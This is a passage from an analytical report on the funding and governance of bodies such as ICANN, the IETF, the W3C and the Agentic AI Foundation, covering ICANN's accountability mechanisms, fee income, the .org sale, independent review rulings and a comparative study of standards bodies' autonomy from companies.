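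KFF's interviewees added that a seat does not guarantee influence. Civil society members often serve without pay or staff, but have to read the same mass of board papers as officials who have both. Gavi's recipient governments have asked for stronger representation and more committee chairs, and its governance committee has set up a task force on the request. The committee also wants an outside review in 2026 to assess whether the governance model still suits Gavi's circumstances. Donors would have to agree to any change that reduced their influence, and Gavi is still trying to collect the rest of its $10 billion from them.

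## ICANN: fees from the industry it oversees and the end of US government control

Gavi's hardest test came when a government stopped funding it, but ICANN does not depend on government money. The US government controlled ICANN through a contract for eighteen years, until 2016, while domain-name companies funded it. Those companies still fund ICANN, which still sets the terms on which they operate.

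### The directory and the companies in it

The domain name system translates the names people prefer into the numbers computers use to find one another on the internet. When someone types www.example.org into a browser, the computer passes the name to a resolver, usually the internet provider's. If the resolver does not already have the number, it queries one of the root servers, which direct it to the servers for .org. Those direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the number. The root servers all use one short file, the root zone, which lists more than 1,400 top-level domains such as .com, .org and .de. A top-level domain missing from this file does not work for ordinary users.

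A registry keeps the list of domain names under one ending. Verisign, a US company, runs .com, and the nonprofit Public Interest Registry runs .org. Registrars such as GoDaddy sell the names to the public. ICANN decides which generic endings enter the root zone, signs contracts with their registries and accredits the registrars. Country endings such as .de mostly follow national rules. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the corporation holds no regulatory authority from any government and may not regulate what websites contain. Its power comes from its contracts, because a registry that loses its contract can lose its ending.

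### Eighteen years under US contract

In the internet's early decades, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept its central lists under US research contracts. Another contractor, Network Solutions, had a monopoly on selling .com names. By 1998 this arrangement looked too informal for a commercial network, and in June the US Commerce Department published a policy statement, the White Paper, that proposed handing the work to a private nonprofit corporation. Postel's circle incorporated ICANN in California that September, and the department signed a memorandum of understanding with it in November. The department expected to withdraw by September 2000 but did not do so until 2016.

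| Year | Step | What the US government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Memorandum of understanding | set ICANN's tasks and judge whether it had finished them |
| 2000 | Contract for the root zone and other central lists | refuse any change to the root zone, or give the work to someone else |
| 2006 | Joint Project Agreement replaces the memorandum | review ICANN's progress |
| 2009 | Affirmation of Commitments replaces the agreement | take part in regular outside reviews; the root-zone contract continues |
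| 2016 | The root-zone contract expires | nothing by contract with ICANN |

The US Department of Commerce paid ICANN nothing under the root-zone contract, but the contract gave the department leverage. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay approval of .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, after receiving thousands of complaints, and ICANN rejected the application in 2007. In 2011 ICANN's chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, joined a domain-name company soon after the board voted to allow hundreds of new endings. In 2012 the department cancelled the tender to renew the contract because no bidder met its terms, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN, which already held the contract, won it again a few months later.

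Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013 made the US government's special role in ICANN harder to defend abroad. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would let its contract with ICANN lapse once ICANN and its users had designed a replacement, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took the department's place. Committees spent two years on the design. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress, most prominently Senator Ted Cruz, barred the department from spending money on the handover until 30 September 2016. Just before that deadline, four states sued to stop the handover. A federal judge in Texas refused to block it on 30 September, and the contract expired that night.

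The US government can no longer refuse changes to the root zone. However, ICANN remains a California corporation subject to the state's courts, and the Commerce Department has a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names.

### The Empowered Community

The committees had to decide who could overrule ICANN's board once the department no longer could. One option was to give ICANN a member in the legal sense, with the broad rights California law gives a nonprofit's members. The 2016 settlement rejected that design, as BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* recounts, and instead created the Empowered Community, an association with the narrower legal role of "designator". The Empowered Community can appoint and remove directors and has a fixed list of other powers.

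Five groups make up the association: the regional registries for numeric addresses, the operators of country domain endings, the organisation that writes policy for generic domain endings, a committee for individual users and a committee of governments. Domain registries and registrars belong to the policy organisation, alongside business and non-commercial users. The groups need broad agreement to use any of the association's powers.

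| Power | Groups in favour, out of five | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or a strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw, or a sale of ICANN's own assets | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |

The process for rejecting a board decision runs as follows:

1. ICANN's secretary notifies the five groups of the decision.
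2. Within 21 days, at least one group must accept a petition against it.
3. Within another seven days, a second group must support the petition.
4. The groups discuss the matter, usually at an open forum.
5. Each group supports the petition, objects or abstains, and the thresholds above apply.

On paper, the Empowered Community's strongest power is over directors. The board has sixteen voting members. A nominating committee chooses eight, the address registries, the country operators and the generic-names organisation choose two each, individual users choose one, and the president holds the last seat. The community must appoint the nominees, so BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* describes its appointing role as recording and transmitting other people's choices. Its power to remove directors is more substantial. Before taking a seat, each director except the president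 signs a resignation letter that takes effect if the community decides to remove them, for any reason or none. Directors may serve at most three consecutive three-year terms.

The community groups have limited power over ICANN's budget. If they reject one, ICANN operates under a caretaker budget while the board writes another. This protects the domain system from political disputes, but it also means the community can delay new spending without being able to stop the spending that the caretaker budget covers.

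When the US government loosened its hold in 2009, ICANN promised regular outside reviews of its accountability, security work and handling of registration data, and it added that promise to its bylaws in 2016. The reviews fell behind, and in May 2026 the board adopted a bylaw that formally paused them, citing overlapping review cycles, the workload on volunteers and delays in carrying out earlier recommendations, according to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*.

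The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual users, objected in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the last accountability review reported in May 2020 and the next might not report until September 2029. It also accused ICANN of putting the next round of new domain endings, which brings in revenue, ahead of reviews that the bylaws require. The petition needed the support of one other group within seven days. Chew (2026), in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, forwarded the news that the generic-names council would not join, and ASO (2026), the body for the address registries, received no comments in favour. Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*, recorded that no group had offered support by 8 June, which ended the petition.

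The petition failed at a stage where support from one more group would have been enough, so high thresholds cannot explain the result. The other groups mostly did not share the complaint. ALAC's own evidence also partly supports the board's case. ALAC complains that ICANN has still not properly carried out recommendations from a review that finished in 2018, and another review would add to the backlog. But the board paused a check on itself, and the groups best placed to object include many people with business before ICANN. Nobody petitioned against the budget for the year from July 2026, which was covered by the same 21-day window.

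### Complaints and independent panels

A person or company harmed by a decision can challenge it directly in two ways. The cheaper is to file a reconsideration request with the board. The requester must allege that ICANN broke its own policies, ignored important information or relied on false information. An ombudsman gives an opinion first, then a board committee makes a recommendation, and the full board decides within 135 days. ICANN pays the ordinary costs. Because the board makes the final ruling on challenges to its own decisions, this process serves mainly to correct oversights and to make the board publish its reasons.

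The Independent Review Process goes further, because outsiders decide. The complainant and ICANN each pick one panellist, and those two pick a third. Under the bylaws, all three should come from a standing panel of at least seven people with legal expertise, who serve five-year terms and must be independent of ICANN. The three panellists examine whether an act or omission by the board or, since 2016, by staff broke the articles or bylaws. They review the facts afresh, but they may not replace the directors' fiduciary judgement with their own if the directors' judgement was reasonable.

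Under the current bylaws, a panel's ruling is binding, and a court can enforce it if the board refuses to comply. The panel may declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that ICANN hold off from acting until it has considered the ruling. Its listed powers do not include awarding damages or ordering ICANN to sign a contract with the winner, so a successful complainant may still have to rely on ICANN to correct the violation.

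### Governments as advisers

National governments send representatives to the Governmental Advisory Committee. No serving government official may be a director, and the committee has only a non-voting liaison on the board. Its influence comes from consensus advice, meaning advice to which no member government formally objects. According to Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws*, the board can reject such advice only with at least 60 per cent of its votes, and must then try to find a solution that both sides accept.

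On a board of sixteen, the 60 per cent rule requires ten votes, one more than the nine that a policy affecting outsiders needs anyway. An earlier proposal for two thirds would have required eleven. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal attacked that proposal as a threat to ICANN's independence, though it would have required only one more vote than the 60 per cent rule.

Governments have more influence over the board than the voting rules suggest. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* points to the burden of the procedure, which can shape a decision before any vote. The board defied governments over .xxx in 2011. It deferred to South American governments over .amazon, which they opposed because of the region's name, and later lost before a review panel. A safeguard added in 2016 stops governments from advising the board and then voting on a challenge to the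 result. If the Empowered Community wants to challenge a board action based on governments' consensus advice, governments lose their vote, and a power that normally needs support from four groups needs only three.

### Where the money comes from

ICANN charges the companies it contracts with. A registry for a newer generic domain ending pays about $25,000 a year and, once it has enough names, about 25 cents for each year a name is registered or renewed. The registrar pays another 20 cents, up from 18 cents before July 2025, and usually passes it on to the customer. A .com name brings ICANN about 45 cents a year, a small part of what its owner pays.

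Because ICANN's fee per domain name is so small, its income depends on volume, and much of that volume is in .com. Verisign pays ICANN 25 cents a year for each of around 160 million .com names, or some $40 million. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) forecast spending on operations of $148 million to $151 million for the year to June 2026, so Verisign's payment for .com would cover a little over a quarter. ICANN's income was higher, at $143 million in the first ten months of the year, or about $170 million at a full-year rate, so .com supplied about 23 per cent of it. Even if every other payer were tiny, the effective number of payers would be about eighteen, and all of them would belong to one industry.

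Verisign cannot easily use this share as a threat. It cannot withhold its fees without breaching the contract that gives it .com, which is worth far more to it than $40 million. ICANN also depends on Verisign, since nobody else could replace its payment. The registrars have more direct power, because under ICANN's standard agreement with them, registrars that account for two thirds of the registrars' fees must approve those fees. The companies under contract therefore have a say over part of their regulator's income, and they also have seats in the organisation that writes the policies. Compared with Gavi, ICANN is less vulnerable to any single payer stopping its money, but less independent of its payers as a group.

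ICANN's funding depends on volume, so it suffers when growth slows. ICANN's *FY26 Budget* (2025) reported that funding had stayed flat in the year to June 2024 and that the organisation had cut costs. In the first ten months of FY26, from July 2025 to April 2026, ICANN took in $17 million more than planned, and it expected a surplus. The ICANN (2026) notice on the next year's plans raised the funding forecast again and left spending unchanged.

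### The 2026 round of new endings

Besides its yearly fees, ICANN charges companies that apply to run new domain endings. It charged $185,000 per application in a large round in 2012 and $227,000 in the next, which opened in 2026. The window closed on 12 August 2026 with more than 1,600 applications, about 300 fewer than in 2012, according to CircleID's *After the Close*. At the list price, the fees for 1,600 applications total about $363 million.

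CircleID's *ICANN to Refund About $24,000 per Full-Fee New gTLD Application* reported in December that 1,606 applications remained by 16 November. Of these, 46 came through a support programme that cuts the fee by 75 to 85 per cent. When ICANN set the fee, it said that a large number of applications would lead to a refund, and in December it put the refund at about $24,000 for each full fee.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
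|---|---|---|
| Full fees | 1,560 × $227,000 | $354.1 million |
| Supported applications | 46 × $34,050 to $56,750 | $1.6 to $2.6 million |
| Refunds | 1,560 × $24,000, plus 46 × $3,600 to $6,000 | −$37.6 to −$37.7 million |
| Left with ICANN | | about $318 to $319 million |

The $319 million in fees from the round is more than two years of ICANN's spending on operations, but it has to pay for years of evaluation, legal disputes and technical checks. ICANN reports the programme separately from operations. In the year to June 2026 the programme was on course to cost $35 million and a grant scheme another $7 million, which brought total spending to between $190 million and $193 million. ICANN's return of about a tenth of the fees suggests that it was not running the round to make money.

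The recurring income is a better reason for concern. If 1,000 of the applications succeed, their fixed fees would bring in $25 million a year, about a sixth of current spending on operations, not counting fees on names sold. This income goes into the ordinary budget, and ICANN receives it whether or not anyone uses the endings. CircleID's *Governance Theater*, an essay by Sophia Bekele that calls the programme a "toll booth", notes that Google and Amazon paid $25,000 a year for endings they left idle.

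ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) counted 1,615 applications from 481 applicants in October, and 465 of the applicants came from North America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. One company, Link Freedom Group of Malta, says it applied for more than 300 domain endings, close to a fifth of the total. More than 1,100 applications named a second choice in case someone else wanted the first.

When several applicants want the same domain ending, ICANN's last resort is an auction, and ICANN receives the proceeds. In the 2012 round, rivals could avoid this by settling among themselves, often by holding a private auction and sharing the money among the losers. The 2026 rules ban such deals. Governments had pressed for limits on them, and the ban is reasonable because private payouts reward people who apply only to be bought off. But ICANN still has a conflict of interest, because it writes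 the rules for the contest and receives the winning bid. ICANN has reduced this conflict, though not removed it, by keeping past auction proceeds separate from its operating budget and spending them through a grant program.

### The attempted sale of .org

Charities, clubs and campaigns have used .org since the 1980s, and by 2019 it had about 10.5 million domain names. Its registry, Public Interest Registry, belonged to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that uses the income partly to support internet standards work. The registry's contract with ICANN had limited price rises to 10 per cent a year.

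In June 2019 ICANN renewed the .org contract without its price limit, despite receiving more than 3,000 public comments, almost all against the change. ICANN's staff argued that the new terms brought .org into line with the standard contract for newer domain endings, which has no price limits. The argument is weak for an ending with millions of existing users. A new registry has to compete for customers, but a charity that has printed its .org address on its materials for twenty years cannot easily switch.

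In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry charged a wholesale price of $9.93 a year per name and took in roughly $100 million a year. Each $1 increase would add about $10 million a year if no registrants left. Ethos offered to limit increases to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years, which would have allowed a price of about $21. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, was advising Ethos. Critics saw a sign of capture in ICANN's removal of the price cap, followed by a sale to a firm advised by its former chief executive. Nobody has shown that ICANN removed the cap to help a sale, and it had been moving older contracts to its standard terms for some years.

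The contract gave ICANN the right to refuse consent to a change in the registry's control. ICANN asked questions and extended its deadline several times. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN in a letter to reject the sale. He supervised charities in the state and had been investigating. He objected that Ethos had disclosed little about its backers and plans and that the deal would load the registry with debt. Two weeks later ICANN's board refused consent, citing the change from a nonprofit to a for-profit owner and the $360 million of debt the registry would have to service.

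The safeguards of 2016 had little to do with this outcome. The Empowered Community can veto a sale of ICANN's own assets, but the registry belonged to someone else. Public comment and reconsideration requests had already failed to save the price cap. A contract clause, a public campaign by nonprofits and a state official with legal power over ICANN stopped the sale. The board had already put off its decision, so it might have refused without the official's warning letter. But it was hardly choosing freely once the letter arrived, and in this case most .org users were glad of the pressure.

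Namecheap, a registrar, challenged the removal of the price cap in an independent review. In 2022 the panel found that ICANN had breached its transparency duties, but the ruling did not restore the cap.

### A ruling against ICANN over .africa

Two applicants sought .africa in 2012: DotConnectAfrica, a private organisation that Bekele founded, and a South African registry with the support of the African Union Commission. In 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised by consensus that DotConnectAfrica's application should not proceed, and ICANN halted it. DotConnectAfrica asked for reconsideration, lost, and began an independent review.

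In July 2015 the panel ruled for DotConnectAfrica. It found that ICANN's board had failed in its duties of transparency and fairness by acting on the governments' advice without asking for reasons, when the governments had given none. ICANN resumed evaluating the application, as the panel recommended, but the application failed because it lacked the required support of at least 60 per cent of the governments in the region. The African Union Commission had endorsed DotConnectAfrica in 2009 but withdrew its support the next year. The rival's domain ending went live in 2017.

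DotConnectAfrica sued in California, although it had told the review panel that applicants gave up the right to sue and that the panel was therefore their only protection. The trial court held in 2019 that DotConnectAfrica could not win before the panel with this argument and then contradict it by suing, and an appeal court agreed.

The ruling did change ICANN's conduct towards governments. CircleID's *Whose Precedent Gets Remembered*, also by Bekele, argues that the ruling set the principle that ICANN may not simply defer to governments' advice, and that Amazon later relied on it. Amazon won its own review in 2017.

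### Winning without a remedy

Bekele makes the broader complaint in *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* (CircleID, 2026), warning that applicants in the new round may prove that ICANN broke its rules and still not get the domain ending they paid to apply for. She cites her own case and that of .web, which the registry company Afilias lost in a 2016 auction to a bidder that Verisign was secretly financing. In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by not deciding whether the winner had broken the rules. The panel left that decision to ICANN, whose board later let the result stand. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, began a second review and withdrew it in July 2026.

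According to Bekele, ICANN argued in the .web dispute that a review panel had no authority to order the steps needed to grant the domain, and in the .africa dispute that DotConnectAfrica should have returned to the review process instead of going to court. She finds the two replies hard to reconcile, and together they do send an applicant back to a process that cannot order the remedy it wants. The first is still a fair reading of the bylaws, and it resembles the practice of courts in many countries, which strike down a public body's unlawful decision and send it back but seldom make the decision themselves.

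Bekele has an obvious interest, and her two cases are not the whole record. Five of the better-known rulings against ICANN had different results.

| Dispute | Ruling | Rival for the ending? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | 2010 | no | ICANN approved it in 2011 |
| .africa | 2015 | yes | the winner of the ruling failed the resumed evaluation |
| .amazon | 2017 | no | ICANN let Amazon's application proceed in 2019 |
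| .web | 2021 | yes | ICANN kept the auction winner |
| .org price cap | 2022 | not applicable | the contract without a cap stayed in force |

The two complainants who got what they wanted had no competing applicants. Governments had opposed them, and no other obstacle remained once a panel found that ICANN had handled the opposition badly. In the contested cases, a remedy for one applicant would have taken the domain ending from another, who might have done nothing wrong. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and Amazon had far more money for a long fight than DotConnectAfrica. Still, the pattern fits limits on what the panels could do better than a general refusal by ICANN to obey the panels.

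Independent review offers little comfort to the 2026 applicants, who expect competition, judging by how many named a second choice. Even an applicant who wins a review may wait a long time. The bylaws call for a ruling within six months of filing, but the first .web review took about two and a half years. Each side also pays its own lawyers unless the panel finds the other's case frivolous or abusive, so a breach costs ICANN little beyond its own legal fees and the panel's fees. Letting the panel annul a decision, set a deadline for a new one and order a refund of the application fee would address much of Bekele's complaint without requiring three arbitrators to choose who runs part of the internet. The change would need approval from ICANN's board and, because independent review is among the fundamental bylaws, from the Empowered Community.

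## Internet and web standards bodies: member fees and company engineers

Bodies such as the IETF and the W3C write technical standards for the internet and the web. Unlike ICANN, they have no contracts through which to enforce their rules, and they cannot fine firms that ignore them. Their standards matter because companies build them into products, and many of the engineers who write the standards work for those companies.

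### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security, which the IETF maintains. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop its two oldest versions in 2020. After that, an online shop could still legally use a server that supported only those versions, but most of its customers would see a warning instead of the shop. The IETF formally retired the two versions in March 2021, after the browser makers' decision had made them impractical for public websites.

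Standards become binding in practice once the leading products follow them and large customers begin to require them in contracts. In Europe, some standards also acquire legal force. A standard that the leading firms do not need stays optional for a long time. In 1998 the IETF published IPv6 to replace an address format that was running out of numbers. Twenty years later, only about a quarter of Google's users reached it over IPv6, because a network that switched early bore the cost and gained little until others had switched too.

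The IETF's current work on AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, may run into the same difficulty. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that one working group is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content. The group does not aim to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. A crawler that ignores them still works, whereas a browser that departs from the encryption standard cannot connect, so the new standard will bind only operators who want to comply or who fear legal action. A second group is designing cryptographic identification for crawlers. If it succeeds, sites could turn away crawlers that do not identify themselves, which would give operators a practical reason to cooperate.

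### The IETF: individuals without votes

The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, whoever pays their salaries. A proposal passes through four steps:

1. A working group drafts it, mostly by email and in public.
2. The group's chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, meaning that the group has dealt with every serious technical objection even if some objectors remain unhappy.
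3. The whole IETF gets a period for comment.
4. A steering group of about fifteen engineers approves the document or sends it back.

The chairs weigh arguments rather than count supporters, so a hundred people in favor cannot settle a matter if one person has found a flaw that nobody can answer. In principle, a company should gain nothing by sending fifty engineers to repeat the same opinion. The appointment rules also aim to limit any one company's influence. The steering group is picked by a nominating committee, whose ten voting members are drawn at random from regular participants, with no more than two from any one employer.

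These rules govern opinions, but companies supply most of the labour. If a thousand engineers each gave the IETF a tenth of their working year, and each cost an employer $250,000 a year, their time would be worth $25 million a year, about three times what the IETF's main donor gives it. A company can decide which problems its engineers work on, and proposals rarely advance without engineers. Antoine reviews earlier research which found that participants' employers play a central part in how the IETF makes decisions.

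The IETF's main donor is the Internet Society, which still owns the .org registry. The IETF announced that the society would contribute $47.1 million from 2024 to 2029, rising from $7.3 million a year in the first three years to $8.4 million a year in the last three. Registration fees, sponsors and companies that host meetings supply much of the rest of the IETF's funding.

The Internet Society itself depends mainly on the .org registry, which provided $58 million of its $66.2 million revenue in 2025, according to News Ghana's *Internet Society report says 6 billion now online*. In the first eleven months of that year, the society passed about $8.5 million to the IETF, including $1.2 million for an endowment, according to the IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity*. The $8.5 million is about 80 cents for each .org name, if there are still about as many as in 2019. The attempted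 .org sale would have replaced the society's yearly income from the registry with a lump sum. ICANN's decisions about the .org contract still affect the budget of the IETF, which writes the domain name system's standards.

The endowment could one day make the IETF less dependent, but more than nine tenths of the new money in those eleven months came from the Internet Society. Other donors gave $114,000, less than half of what the IETF had budgeted.

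The Internet Society has few ways to turn its money into influence over standards. The company that handles the IETF's money and contracts is legally part of the society and, according to the IETF's *Financial statements*, shares its tax exemption, but the society appoints only a minority of its directors. The IAB, a committee of senior IETF engineers, selects a trustee of the society. Someone who loses an argument in a working group can appeal to the steering group and then to the IAB, while the trustees hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are inadequate. The society sells no network equipment, so it has little reason to prefer one protocol over another. The greater danger for the IETF is losing the society's money, perhaps because the registry loses the right to run .org.

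### The W3C: paying members and one vote each

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994. Universities and research institutes in the United States, Europe and Asia ran it jointly until January 2023, when it became a nonprofit corporation. Most of its income comes from membership dues. The largest American companies have paid roughly $77,000 a year, and small nonprofits less than a tenth of that. Each member has one vote when the W3C consults them on a draft standard, regardless of what it pays, and members elect most of the directors.

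| | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | individuals | representatives of members, invited experts |
| Main money | Internet Society, meeting fees, sponsors | membership dues |
| Working groups decide by | rough consensus | consensus, with votes as a last resort |
| Final approval | steering group of engineers | staff, after a review by members |
| Who settles objections | steering group, then the IAB | a council of mostly elected advisers |

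Berners-Lee had the final word on objections until the 2023 reorganisation, when the W3C gave that power to the council. He was widely respected and did not face re-election, so he could overrule a large company, but nobody could easily overrule him. The council spreads the power among more people, most of them elected by members. According to Antoine, researchers credit the W3C's staff and its former director with more resistance to corporate pressure than the IETF's volunteers could offer.

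The W3C's fees are too small to give a large company much power. If Google stopped paying, the W3C would lose about $77,000 and could probably make up the loss. The W3C would suffer far more if Google refused to implement its standards, a danger that an official described to Antoine. Browser makers have already used this kind of power. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera disagreed with the W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages, and formed their own group to develop it. The W3C kept a competing version for years, then agreed in 2019 to let the browser makers' group maintain the standard.

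### Board seats with a price: the Agentic AI Foundation

Some consortia sell formal power directly. The leading current example is the Agentic AI Foundation, which the AI company Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. It deals with AI agents, programs in which an AI model uses other software to carry out tasks. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the new foundation a protocol it had created, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and databases. In August 2026 the foundation also took in Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents hand work to one another. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) described the move as protection against control by a single vendor.

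The foundation is a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that houses open-source projects. A directed fund collects and spends money for a group of projects under the parent's legal roof. In a sister fund for the financial industry, the governing board needs the parent's approval to amend the charter, according to the Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its price list:

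| Tier | Yearly dues | Board representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 | a guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | one elected seat, shared by the tier |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | none guaranteed |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | free | none, and no vote |

These prices apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more. The Platinum tier is full. Its terms once offered "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, and now offer "direct input".

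Gold members probably pay more in total than Platinum members. At least 25 companies and foundations have joined the Gold tier, counting the 18 that *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) named in February and the seven that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October. At list prices, eight Platinum members bring in $2.8 million and 25 Gold members $5 million. Across both tiers, the effective number of payers is about 31, which looks reassuring on question one, about who pays. The answer to question three, about who appoints, is not reassuring, because the Platinum members are entitled to eight seats and the Gold members share one.

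All eight people on the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board work for companies. Seven come from Platinum members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the eighth, from Shopify, represents the Gold tier. Each Platinum member also has one representative on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. By October the foundation had 305 members, including the Gates Foundation, a Gold member. The US standards agency, NIST, is the only government standards body among them and has no vote because it joined as an Associate.

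This money buys limited power. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction. MCP's rules give roles to individuals rather than companies, which the original Model Context Protocol governance proposal said was meant to "prevent capture by any single organization".

But the same Model Context Protocol rules let two lead maintainers veto any decision and appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to the rules, and a change needs the support of two thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. Both leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky, who was introduced as the second lead in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026), came to Anthropic from Microsoft. Because maintainers keep their roles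 when they change employers, the balance among companies can shift whenever one of them hires a maintainer.

Anthropic's staff hold the final say over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic gave away, although no rule reserves that role for them. Their power is limited in practice because the core maintainers include engineers from OpenAI and Amazon, the leads have to explain their reasons in public, and the licence allows anyone to copy the specification and develop it separately. If Anthropic's rivals did that, it would lose most of what makes MCP valuable. In January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly released an extension for interactive displays, based partly on OpenAI's work, which suggests that the rivals still find the arrangement tolerable. MCP is too new to show what would happen if Anthropic's commercial interest clearly diverged from the other companies' interests.

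### Antoine's twelve bodies

The IETF, the W3C and the Agentic AI Foundation differ in their rules, their money and their subject matter, so comparing two or three of them cannot show which differences matter. Antoine compared twelve bodies and asked what accompanies high informal autonomy from companies. They were:

- *Internet and web:* the IETF, the W3C, ICANN, RIPE (which hands out internet addresses in and around Europe) and OASIS
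- *Telecoms and electronics:* the IEEE, ETSI, 3GPP, Ecma International, the Open Mobile Alliance and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T)
- *Distributed computing:* the Open Grid Forum

Antoine also interviewed eleven officials from six of these bodies in 2021. Six were staff, three came from industry and two from universities.

Twelve cases are too few for ordinary regression, so Antoine used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. Regression estimates how much an outcome changes, on average, with each factor. This method looks for recipes, meaning combinations of conditions under which bodies tend to have the outcome, and it allows several recipes to lead to the same result. It works as follows:

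1. *Score each body from 0 to 1 on each condition.* On age, a body of 18 years scores close to 0, one of 27 years scores 0.5, and one of 35 years scores close to 1.
2. *Score the combinations.* A body's score for a combination is its lowest score on any part of it. If it scores 0.9 for being old and 0.3 for being in the news, it scores 0.3 for being both.
3. *Look for necessary conditions.* A condition is necessary if it is present almost whenever autonomy is high. Antoine required a score of 0.9 on this test.
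4. *Look for sufficient combinations.* A combination passes if the bodies that fit it are also autonomous, to a degree called consistency.

If *x* is a body's score for the combination and *y* its score for autonomy, then

consistency = sum of the smaller of *x* and *y* ÷ sum of *x*

Suppose two bodies score 0.8 and 0.4 for a combination, and 0.6 and 0.7 for autonomy. The consistency is (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.83, which passes Antoine's cut-off of 0.8.

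Antoine considered four conditions: the body's formal rules, media attention, age and the complexity of its field. Antoine measured formal rules with an index of eleven items, such as whether participants must pay, whether the rules require a balance of interests and whether there is a quorum. The measure of media attention was the number of news articles from 2006 to 2020 that named the body in the headline or first paragraph. For complexity, Antoine used the share of technical words in the body's mission statement, counting a word as technical if it had at most two synonyms.

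No single condition was necessary for high informal autonomy. Four combinations were sufficient:

| Example | Formal rules | Age | Media attention | Complexity | Bodies | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | strong | young | high | low | 1 | 0.97 |
| IEEE, RIPE | strong | old | low | low | 3 | 0.90 |
| ITU-T | weak | old | high | low | 1 | 0.88 |
| IETF | strong | old | high | high | 1 | 0.89 |

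Antoine reads the table as showing that strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. ICANN was young, but it had strong rules and the press watched it. Bodies such as the IEEE get little press coverage but have long-established procedures and a reputation to protect. The ITU-T has weak formal rules, but its age and its visibility as part of the United Nations appear to compensate. Complexity is the hardest condition to offset. Only the IETF combines a highly technical field with high autonomy, and it barely qualified even with every other condition in its favour.

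The interviews suggest that complexity matters because working groups expect objections in technical terms, and companies employ most of the people who can frame them. "You can object, but the objection has to be technical," one official told Antoine. Another said their organisation lacked the staff to oversee all its working groups.

### What the measure captures

ICANN had the highest informal autonomy of the twelve bodies, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Open Mobile Alliance, a mobile industry body, had the lowest, at 0. Antoine's measure adds two indicators, the share of board members who do not work for a company or business association and the number of staff. A large staff plausibly helps independence, since a body with its own experts depends less on what companies tell it. But counting staff also means that a body can raise its score by hiring.

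If the two indicators count equally and each runs from 0 to 1, a body with no company employees on its board and hardly any staff would score 0.5. A body whose directors all came from companies would also score 0.5 if it had the largest staff of the twelve, though few people would call the two equally independent.

Antoine's checks with other indicators show that the ranking depends on which one is used. Replacing staff with budget size gives almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.98), because rich bodies also have many staff. Replacing staff with the share of revenue from corporate membership fees lowers the correlation to 0.61. The measure therefore partly reflects a body's size.

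The index of formal rules probably also overstates ICANN's independence because of how it scores funding. It gives full marks to a body funded by charges for its services and none to a body funded only by membership fees. ICANN is funded by service charges, so it should score well, much as fee-funded regulators do on Gilardi and Maggetti's index.

The four successful combinations also rest on few cases. Four conditions allow sixteen combinations, but the twelve bodies fill only seven, and three of the four successful ones have a single body each. One of those bodies is the ITU-T, an odd fit for a study of bodies outside intergovernmental structures because it belongs to a UN agency. The results also depend on the consistency cut-off. Two bodies had high media attention and none of the other three conditions, and their combination reached a consistency of 0.76. With a cut-off of 0.75, media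 attention alone would have looked sufficient for high autonomy. Another statistic in Antoine's results counts against that reading, since the same combination is almost as consistent with low autonomy.

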